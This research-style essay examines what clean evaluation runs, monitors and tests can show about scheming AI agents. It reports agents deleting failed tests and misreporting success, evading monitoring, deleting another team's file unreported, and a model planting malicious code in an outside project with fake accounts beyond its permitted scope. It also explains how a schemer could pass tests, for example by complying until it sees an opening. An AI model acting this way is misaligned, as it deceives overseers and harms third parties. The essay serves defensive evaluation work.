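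Commitment can help the defender even more when inspections raise false alarms. Avenhaus considers a case in which each false alarm harms both sides. If the inspected state always obeyed, the inspector would prefer to stop inspecting to avoid false alarms, which would give the state a reason to cheat. An inspector that credibly promises to inspect in every case can avoid this problem. It announces a false-alarm rate just high enough that the state gains nothing by cheating, and the state obeys. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the idea to an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time, and there the inspected side obeys as long as some inspections remain. A company should therefore probably not reveal when its reviewers have used up their hours for the week.

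### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have argued about a similar problem. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probability of each decision the terrorists would make, such as which target to attack, much as they would estimate the probability of an earthquake or a reactor fault.

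In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called this a fundamental problem. It wanted the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action to be "an output of analysis, not an input". The Department of Homeland Security's probabilities reflected past events, but a terrorist looks ahead and adjusts to any weakness he can see. The committee recommended against using the assessment until the department had fixed this and several other faults, including mathematical errors. The department replied that it would incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later versions.

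Five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), explained the objection more plainly in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* by imagining the method applied to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and another to their using aeroplanes as weapons, and the product would have made the risk look insignificant. This isn't entirely fair, since any exact plot is unlikely in advance and the risks of many unlikely plots add up. Their better point is that the terrorists picked a target and weapon to serve their purpose, rather than drawing them from a distribution. The alternatives that Parnell and colleagues recommend all start from the attacker's objectives and calculate his best action.

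Many of these assessments multiply threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this formula can misdirect defensive spending, partly because it leaves out correlations between the three numbers. That omission matters in the ports example, where the smuggler's advantage comes entirely from the correlation between where he ships and where customs is weak.

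Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the established approach by arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect a terrorist is not fundamentally different from a natural hazard or a machine. Their argument has some merit, because an analyst who is unsure what a terrorist will do can still express that uncertainty as a probability, using everything known about how terrorists plan.

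Brown and Cox answered with small counterexamples. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might carry out whichever attack is ranked first, so any ranking, even a random one, would turn out to be right.

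Another of their examples doesn't require the attacker to see the defender's analysis. An attacker has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts deaths to 200,000 under either. If the attacker knows only the two percentages, he chooses B. Heavy preparation for B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, against 480,000 for light preparation for both. If he can also find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A when it wouldn't, heavy preparation for B still saves 540,000, but light preparation for both saves 576,000. The defender's best choice therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the two percentages don't include.

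In their most useful example for a control evaluation, the defender has past results for two kinds of attack but does not know that some of the attackers were much more skilled than others.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

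Both groups succeed about twice as often with B. Attack A looks worse in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly used it. A defender who relied on that row would spend the money on protection against A, and if the attackers then switched to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A red team's results could mislead in the same way if its best members all worked on code changes. The results for each kind of task would then partly depend on who attacked it, whereas a scheming agent would bring the same skill to all of them.

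Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the terrorists have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Brown and Cox are right on both points, but neither point shows that their methods would work well in practice.

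Much of the disagreement goes away if the probabilities come from a model of how the attacker decides, because they will then change when the defences change. Unless the red team chose its attempts by looking for weak points, the mixture of attempts in a control evaluation is a fixed list of attack probabilities that does not change with the defences. Reweighting it to match ordinary work only produces another fixed list.

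### What the agent knows

A real AI agent may know very little about its safeguards, such as whether a monitor reads its work, how the monitor scores it or which tasks human reviewers look at most closely. It would also have trouble finding out, because an agent that tested its monitor with a real attack might lose its access the first time. Munich's fare-dodgers could ride every day and pay an occasional fine. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) notes that the standard argument for leader-follower models depends on the attacker being able to watch the defender over time before acting. If the agent can't do this, a fully informed smuggler is a poor model of it, and the 40% may be far too pessimistic.

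This objection is a good reason not to treat the worst case as a forecast, but it doesn't justify treating the average as a limit. A company that relies on the average assumes that the agent's choices are unrelated to the monitor's weaknesses. That is a claim about what the agent knows, and the company should state and support it. In the ports example, a limit of 5% holds only if the smuggler finds the small port no more than about 4% of the time. Customs could not establish that by inspecting more containers, because the uncertainty is about the smuggler.

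The company could keep the monitor's scores and the reviewers' decisions away from the agent, then test whether the agent can predict which transcripts the monitor will flag. Poor predictions would be weak evidence that it can't, since a scheming agent might hide what it knew. They would also provide little evidence about a successor trained on newer material, which could include published descriptions of the monitor. An agent may not need inside information to guess that a monitor does worse on long, unusual jobs than on short, routine ones.

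The company can also choose safeguards that depend less on the agent's ignorance. Korzhyk and colleagues show that, for a broad class of security games, the defender's best schedule against an attacker who watches is also a best response to one who can't. The main condition is that a patrol able to cover a set of targets could also cover any part of that set. The defender then doesn't need to know how much the attacker has seen. But the result often fails if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as an agent running in many copies might. The even split across the three ports avoids this problem too, because no port is weaker than another, but it depends on customs having measured all three correctly.

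If the company can neither even out its protection nor justify an estimate of what the agent knows, Brown and Cox advise considering every probability consistent with the evidence and preparing for the worst of them. For the original ports, this means planning for a smuggler who gets 40% through, even though customs may have good reason to think that most smugglers will get much less through.

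## What clean runs on ordinary work say about a schemer

So far the company has used its 1,000 clean runs only to set the monitor's threshold, but it would also like to count them as evidence about the agent. Doing 1,000 jobs without any sign of trouble must be evidence of something, and statisticians have a simple rule for part of it.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share p of its runs, independently each time. The chance that n runs will all be clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on the rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, later urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation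 with no complications. A surgeon's record of 100 operations without a death is still compatible with a death rate of 3%.

By the same rule, 520 clean trials give an upper bound of about 0.58%, and the company's 1,000 clean runs give 0.3%. The agent does 20,000 runs each week, so the company's record is compatible with up to 60 incidents a week. An agent that misbehaved once in 20,000 runs would do so about once a week and still have a 95% chance of finishing the evaluation with a clean record.

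The rule requires independent trials, but evaluators often write many tasks from one template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey sampling. If tasks come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the company's 1,000 runs count as about 526 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.57%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation.

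The bound also applies only to the workload that produced it because, as Kaur points out, all the harm could occur in cases the test almost never samples.

### How far a clean record should move a belief

The company would like to know which of two kinds of agent it has, a dangerous one or an acceptable one, and a bound on a rate does not tell it. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a result is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other. If a dangerous agent visibly misbehaves in a share q₁ of runs and an acceptable one in a share q₀, Kaur gives the likelihood ratio for n clean runs as

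[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The company multiplies its earlier odds that the agent is dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out a dangerous agent.

A clean record is much weaker evidence against rare faults than against common ones. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests. If the dangerous model does harm on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%, the dangerous model is 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to produce a clean run. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand would lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 44%. If both rates are ten times as high, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%.

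Kaur uses this formula to derive a graded series of claims and the number of clean trials each one requires. The acceptable model's rate is always half the dangerous model's.

| Claim | Dangerous rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a stated 95% bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
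| A dangerous model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With 1,000 clean runs, the company can make every claim in the table about a fault that a dangerous agent would show in 1% of runs. For a fault it would show in 0.1% of runs, the company can state only the bound. How strong a claim the company needs depends on the stakes. Kaur calculates that a regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should ask for a factor of 100.

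Kaur, writing partly to answer critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless, points out that 520 clean prompts can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. If the dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts, this is true but a little misleading, because a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the acceptable model. The dangerous model should have failed about five times, and the acceptable one between two and three times.

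A pass is evidence about whether a model is dangerous only if q₁, the chance that a dangerous model would fail the test, differs from q₀, the chance that an acceptable one would. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single pass cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If both are 90%, or both are zero, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

### An agent with nothing to gain on this workload

A scheming agent misbehaves at different times than a careless one, and it may never misbehave on ordinary work. Suppose that before the evaluation, the company thinks there is an 80% chance its agent is honest, a 10% chance it is carelessly misaligned and a 10% chance it is scheming. The careless type misbehaves in 1% of ordinary runs. The scheming type never misbehaves on this workload, because nothing in it is worth the risk. For simplicity, the honest type never misbehaves either. The agent then completes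 500 clean runs.

| Type of agent | Before | Chance of 500 clean runs | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Careless | 10% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Strategic | 10% | 100% | 11.1% |

To get the last column, the company multiplies each type's starting share by its chance of a clean record, then divides by the total, which is about 0.901. The clean runs almost rule out the careless type. They also slightly raise the probability of a strategic agent, because the share the careless type loses goes to the other two types in proportion to their starting shares. An honest agent is therefore still eight times as likely as a strategic one, and any number of further clean runs would leave that ratio unchanged.

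The company has some reason to be pleased, because the total chance that the agent is misaligned has fallen from 20% to about 11%. But nearly all of the remaining chance is that the agent is a schemer, the type of misaligned agent that control evaluations are meant to guard against.

The final 11.1% comes almost entirely from the company's starting assumption of 10%. Statisticians face the same difficulty whenever they estimate the probability of an event that has not happened yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* observes that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends a prior that includes everything the analyst knows: "It is better to be candid than conservative". But candid estimates of scheming differ too. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, put the probability of scheming at about 25% for the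 first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete. If the company started at 25%, with 65% for an honest agent, it would end at about 28%.

### Pooling

Economists study the same problem in signalling games. A sender has a hidden type, and a receiver must infer it from what the sender does. In a separating equilibrium, senders of different types act differently, so the receiver learns which type it faces. In a pooling equilibrium, they act alike and the receiver learns nothing about their type. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people of high and low ability who submit work to a judge who can assess only its quality. When both submit work of the same quality, the judge's estimate of a person's ability doesn't change. AI assistance can make this outcome possible by making it easier for people of low ability to imitate those of high ability.

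*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) applies the idea to an AI adviser that may be friendly or hostile. The person taking the advice chooses which doors to open, with a great prize behind one and a trap behind another. If the hostile adviser would never want the person to have the prize, even to gain trust, advice that leads to the prize proves the adviser friendly. But in a variation where the trap comes in the second round, the hostile adviser can copy anything the friendly one might do to win trust in the first, so the person can't tell them apart.

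A task can separate an honest agent from a schemer only if the schemer would lose more by behaving well than it would gain in trust. Ordinary work seldom meets this condition. A schemer gives up very little by fixing a bug properly and gains more access, so both types of agent fix the bug. Five hundred fixed bugs may also reflect a single decision to behave well on this kind of work, in which case they are not 500 independent pieces of evidence about the agent's aims.

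*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar case in more detail. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would plant a security flaw in 1% of its programs whether or not it is being tested, 1,000 clean tests reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can recognise tests, it passes them all, and the company's estimate stays at 50%.

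An assistant that wants to plant flaws but can't tell a test from real use has to pick one rate of misbehaviour for both. A higher rate would plant more flaws in use but make the assistant more likely to fail the tests. If it gains nothing from honest work, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in use. After a clean set of tests, a company that understood this strategy would still give the assistant a 27% chance of being misaligned. The tests help by catching the assistant more often than not and by forcing it to behave well almost all the time.

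The benefit of extra tests can disappear if deployment sometimes contains a sign that no test could contain. When such signs are common enough, the assistant does best to comply until it sees one, however many tests are added. A scheming agent in a company could follow the same policy without trying to recognise tests, by complying until it sees an opening.

### What the clean runs establish

A company still needs clean runs to measure how many of the main tasks the agent completes and how often it triggers false alarms, although 50 flags in 1,000 runs leave a 95% confidence interval from about 3.7% to 6.5%. Clean runs also put an upper bound on the rate of accidents, such as the agent deleting the wrong files. The rule of three works well for this bound as long as the workload resembles real use, because an accident-prone agent doesn't choose when to fail.

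Clean runs are also good evidence against careless misbehaviour, provided that somebody would have noticed it. Kovařík and colleagues add to their model a "pretend" option, which lets the assistant do whatever best serves its own aims without any risk of detection. A misaligned assistant with this option never has a reason to comply, and its record looks exactly like that of a compliant assistant. Imperfect detection also weakens the evidence against a careless agent. If the company noticed only half of the careless type's misbehaviour, 500 clean runs would reduce that type's share to 0.9% instead of 0.07%.

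The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, is a current example of what a rate on fixed scenarios can support. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another model. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

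A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and it matters to a buyer choosing between those two models. Smaller gaps are less certain. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan weights all 25 scenarios equally, so a company with a different mix of work would have to reweight the scores.

The headline of Cawley's report on the tracker (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reasonably infers from a high score that a model may also misbehave when more is at stake. A low score doesn't show that a model will behave well in those settings, because a schemer has good reason not to cheat when little is at stake. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% is evidence that it seldom cheats on tasks like these when left to itself, but a model that was saving its misconduct for something important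 would also score low.

Even careless cheating can depend heavily on circumstances that a set of scenarios leaves out. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. So 500 clean runs by an agent working alone would be poor evidence of how the same agent would behave in a team.

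### Forecasting rare behaviour

A clean run can still help predict faults that have not yet appeared. A model's replies vary, so a request that got a harmless reply once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to make such predictions. For each request, they estimated the probability of a bad reply, either by generating many replies or by reading the probability of a particular reply directly from the model. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added more requests.

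With 1,000 requests, an evaluator can see how the probability rises from the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1%. Extending that trend gives an estimate for the riskiest 0.001%, which should appear about once in 100,000 requests. To do this, Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that scored higher, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line there.

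The method worked fairly well. Jones and colleagues tested whether a model would give out dangerous chemical or biological information, using 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for that task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

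They also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on the questions a developer most needs to forecast, where the probability of the misaligned answer had stayed below 50% throughout the evaluation.

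All of this assumes that test requests and deployment requests come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and warn that adversaries may adapt and that users may put models to new uses. The assumption may be close enough for an ordinary fault, especially if the company samples from its own records, but it is much less plausible for a schemer. The straight line can only extend a pattern that is already visible among the riskiest requests in the sample. A schemer's probability of misbehaving could be practically zero on every ordinary task and close to one on a kind of task that the sample lacks, and the ten highest scores in the sample would not reveal this.

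### Whether a real schemer would slip

The strategic type in the example has perfect discipline, which no current model seems to have. In 2026, UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat, and used an automated monitor to look for cheating in their reasoning and actions. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Similar lapses occur in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them and misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete.

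If models are this inconsistent, a schemer should also make mistakes, and clean runs would be some evidence that an agent is not a schemer. Suppose a schemer slips in 0.1% of ordinary runs. Its chance of 500 clean runs drops to 61%, and its share after those runs is about 7% instead of 11.1%. The effect grows quickly with more runs or a higher slip rate, as the table shows for the same starting shares.

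| How often the strategic type slips | Its share after 500 clean runs | After 5,000 | After 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 11.1% | 10.6% | 7.0% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 10.6% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 7.0% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The best argument for treating clean runs as evidence against scheming is that a schemer would occasionally slip, and this argument is strong for current models. A company that records 50,000 clean runs, and has good grounds to think a schemer would slip once in 10,000 runs, could nearly rule one out. However, the slip rate is an assumption about an agent that nobody has observed. AISI and Zhang measured only misbehaviour that was detected, and AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds. A schemer disciplined enough to avoid detection would add nothing to these figures, so they can't show that all schemers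 slip.

A slip is also useful evidence only if the company interprets it correctly. Suppose exactly one of the 500 runs contains a suspicious failure. If honest agents never fail in that way, the agent is certainly misaligned, and it is about 90% likely to be the strategic type, since the careless type would usually have failed several times. But if honest agents have a similar accident once in 2,000 runs, the agent is most likely honest, at 82%, and the probability that it is strategic falls to 16%. Kovařík and colleagues note that a strategic AI might favour misbehaviour that could pass for an honest mistake, which is the kind of slip that would change the company's estimates least.

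Reading the agent's reasoning can make slips easier to recognise. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models such as DeepSeek-R1 know a great deal about AI training and have ample room to plan in their scratchpads, where they reason before answering. Those scratchpads show no traces of scheming in normal training, even in a version whose developers put no pressure on them to look harmless. This is better evidence than the same number of clean runs without the reasoning, because a schemer would have to keep its plans out of both its reasoning and its actions. The evidence is weaker where training has penalised suspicious reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI model under such a penalty learned to hide the signs but continued the behaviour.

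The argument from inconsistency will probably also become weaker as models become more reliable. Faisal reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. If better training makes an honest agent more consistent, it may well do the same for a schemer. A slip rate based on last year's models is therefore likely to be too high, so a company that treats clean runs as evidence against scheming should state the rate it assumed and where it got the figure.

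## Models that behave differently when tested

A company that draws conclusions from 1,000 clean runs assumes that its agent behaves in deployment as it did in the evaluation. Car emissions regulators relied on a similar assumption for decades. They put a car on rollers in a laboratory, had a driver follow a set pattern of speeds, and measured the exhaust. The pattern was public and always the same, which made the results comparable between manufacturers.

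In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on American roads with portable instruments. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road too, so neither the instruments nor diesel engines in general could explain the difference.

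In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and ran the full emission controls only when these matched the official test procedure. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

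The laboratory figures were accurate for a car on rollers, and repeating the test would only have made them more precise. Europe responded by adding a test on public roads for new models from September 2017. The car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, in the countryside and on motorways. Regulators at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80.

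An AI evaluation can fail in the same way if its tasks contain signs that ordinary work lacks. Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software was for, and investigators could question them and examine the code. An AI developer may itself be deceived, because training could teach a model to behave better when it recognises a test without anybody intending this, and the behaviour would not be visible in any line of code. The cars were also easy to catch because they broke the emissions limit on every route. A company would learn very little from checking a few jobs done by an agent that misbehaved once in 20,000.

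### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this gap. An auditor picks a property, such as the share of runs in which an agent lies about its work, and gives the agent the same tasks in two kinds of setting. One kind looks like a test and the other looks like ordinary use. If P_T is the rate in the test-like settings and P_D is the rate in the settings that resemble deployment, the Evaluation Differential is

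ED = P_T − P_D

For a bad behaviour, a negative differential means the agent does it more in use than in tests. The Jetta emitted at most the legal limit in the laboratory and at least 15 times the limit on the road, so its differential, in multiples of the limit, was −14 or lower. The definition doesn't require the agent to know it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat signs that an agent knows this as evidence that its behaviour may depend on the setting, and use the differential to measure whether it does.

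A single pooled score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose one agent never lies in tests but lies in 10% of real jobs, while another lies in 5% of both. If an auditor draws half the runs from each setting and reports only the average, both agents will score 5%. More runs would make that figure more precise but would not distinguish the two agents. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove the general point with a more extreme pair, in which one model shows a property in every test and never in use, and the other shows it half the time in both. The company's evaluation is worse than either example because all 1,000 of its clean runs came from a test, so they provide an estimate of P_T but not of P_D.

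What a differential does to a safety claim depends on the kind of claim, and Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four cases.

| Type | Example of a claim | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The agent can carry out this attack | It survives, because the agent did carry it out |
| Degraded | The agent cuts corners in 2% of its jobs | The 2% describes tests and only loosely constrains the rate in use |
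| Inverted | The agent cuts corners in no more than 10% of its jobs | It is false for use, although the test appeared to support it |
| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | It stays weak until somebody can |

An upper limit can also be stable if the test makes the behaviour more likely than ordinary use does. A claim can be undetermined because the auditor lacks access or money, or because the task has no counterpart in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a red team's custom-made scenarios as a typical example of such a task.

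Their example of an inverted claim starts with a test in which a model schemes in 5% of runs. The developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of runs in deployment, which seems to leave a comfortable margin. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The claim fails if the differential is below 5 − 10 = −5 points. A developer that had seen no misbehaviour and promised a rate of at most 1% would have a margin of only one point.

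However, the 20 points are an assumption, and the equation only rearranges the definition. Anybody who knew the differential exactly would already know the rate in deployment and wouldn't need the test. In practice the auditor has to estimate the differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend rebuilding the tasks to resemble ordinary use, running the same version of the model on them, and removing suspected cues one at a time to see which ones change its behaviour. People can check whether they can tell the two sets of tasks apart, but the model may notice something they don't. The estimate is therefore only as good as the imitation of deployment. Williams and colleagues had the same problem when they simulated ChatGPT's tools.

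Estimating the difference takes more runs when the behaviour is rare. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 430 runs in each setting. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 in each. If a schemer were waiting for an opening that appeared in neither set of runs, the measured difference would be zero.

### Whether models recognise tests, and whether it matters

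Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Evaluators usually look for it in the model's written reasoning before it acts. Anthropic has also searched its models' internal states with a tool called a natural language autoencoder. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found signs that a model recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to the research. Anthropic did not measure how the same model behaved on matched tasks without those signs, so these rates do not show whether recognising a test changed what the model did.

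Models may also recognise tests most often in the scenarios where developers most want to see their real behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy.

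Models' written reasoning is a poor guide to what they register internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose weights are public. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate test questions from real users' messages. The best layer of every model scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a judge model found no mention of testing in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the questions with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than others to prompt a mention. The classifier may have partly picked up differences in subject and style, since its test questions came from a benchmark and the ordinary ones from chats. Still, when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the "test" side, it talked about being tested more often, so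 the signal was connected to something the model could express.

Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested is not much better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model's answer doesn't show whether it had recognised the test while it was working, because the question itself may prompt the thought.

The most direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained models to reason about rules against covert action before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models also reasoned more often about being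 tested, which could have produced some of the improvement. The researchers therefore changed that reasoning directly, and found that covert actions became more common when it was suppressed and less common when it was introduced.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the tasks stayed the same and the researchers controlled the model's awareness of being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that at least part of the improvement depended on that awareness. They caution that a test still differs from deployment in many other ways, even when the model's thoughts about being tested are removed. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not how often models act covertly in real use.

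Results from other models are less uniform. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about testing to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which changing awareness had effects that differed in size and direction between models, so an evaluator can't assume that one correction works for every model. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often on being tested.

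### The AISI replays

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose developer had no part in the test. It created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The developer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test allowed internet access by design and ran without Anthropic's cyber safeguards, and Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs.

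In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, and better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools. An agent on a long job periodically replaces its full history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took such a summary from the middle of the incident and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification.

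Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay that contained all 16 facts. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, about four of the facts were usually enough for it to say that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. The explicit order therefore had a large effect where the facts had none, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about the facts. The three attacks despite the order are also worrying.

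Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because its clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers think training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they acknowledge their evidence is indirect.

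The researchers then ran a broader test of 100 simulated hacking challenges on eight models. Each challenge had a permitted target, and they counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
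| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might score worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the reason a developer would hope for.

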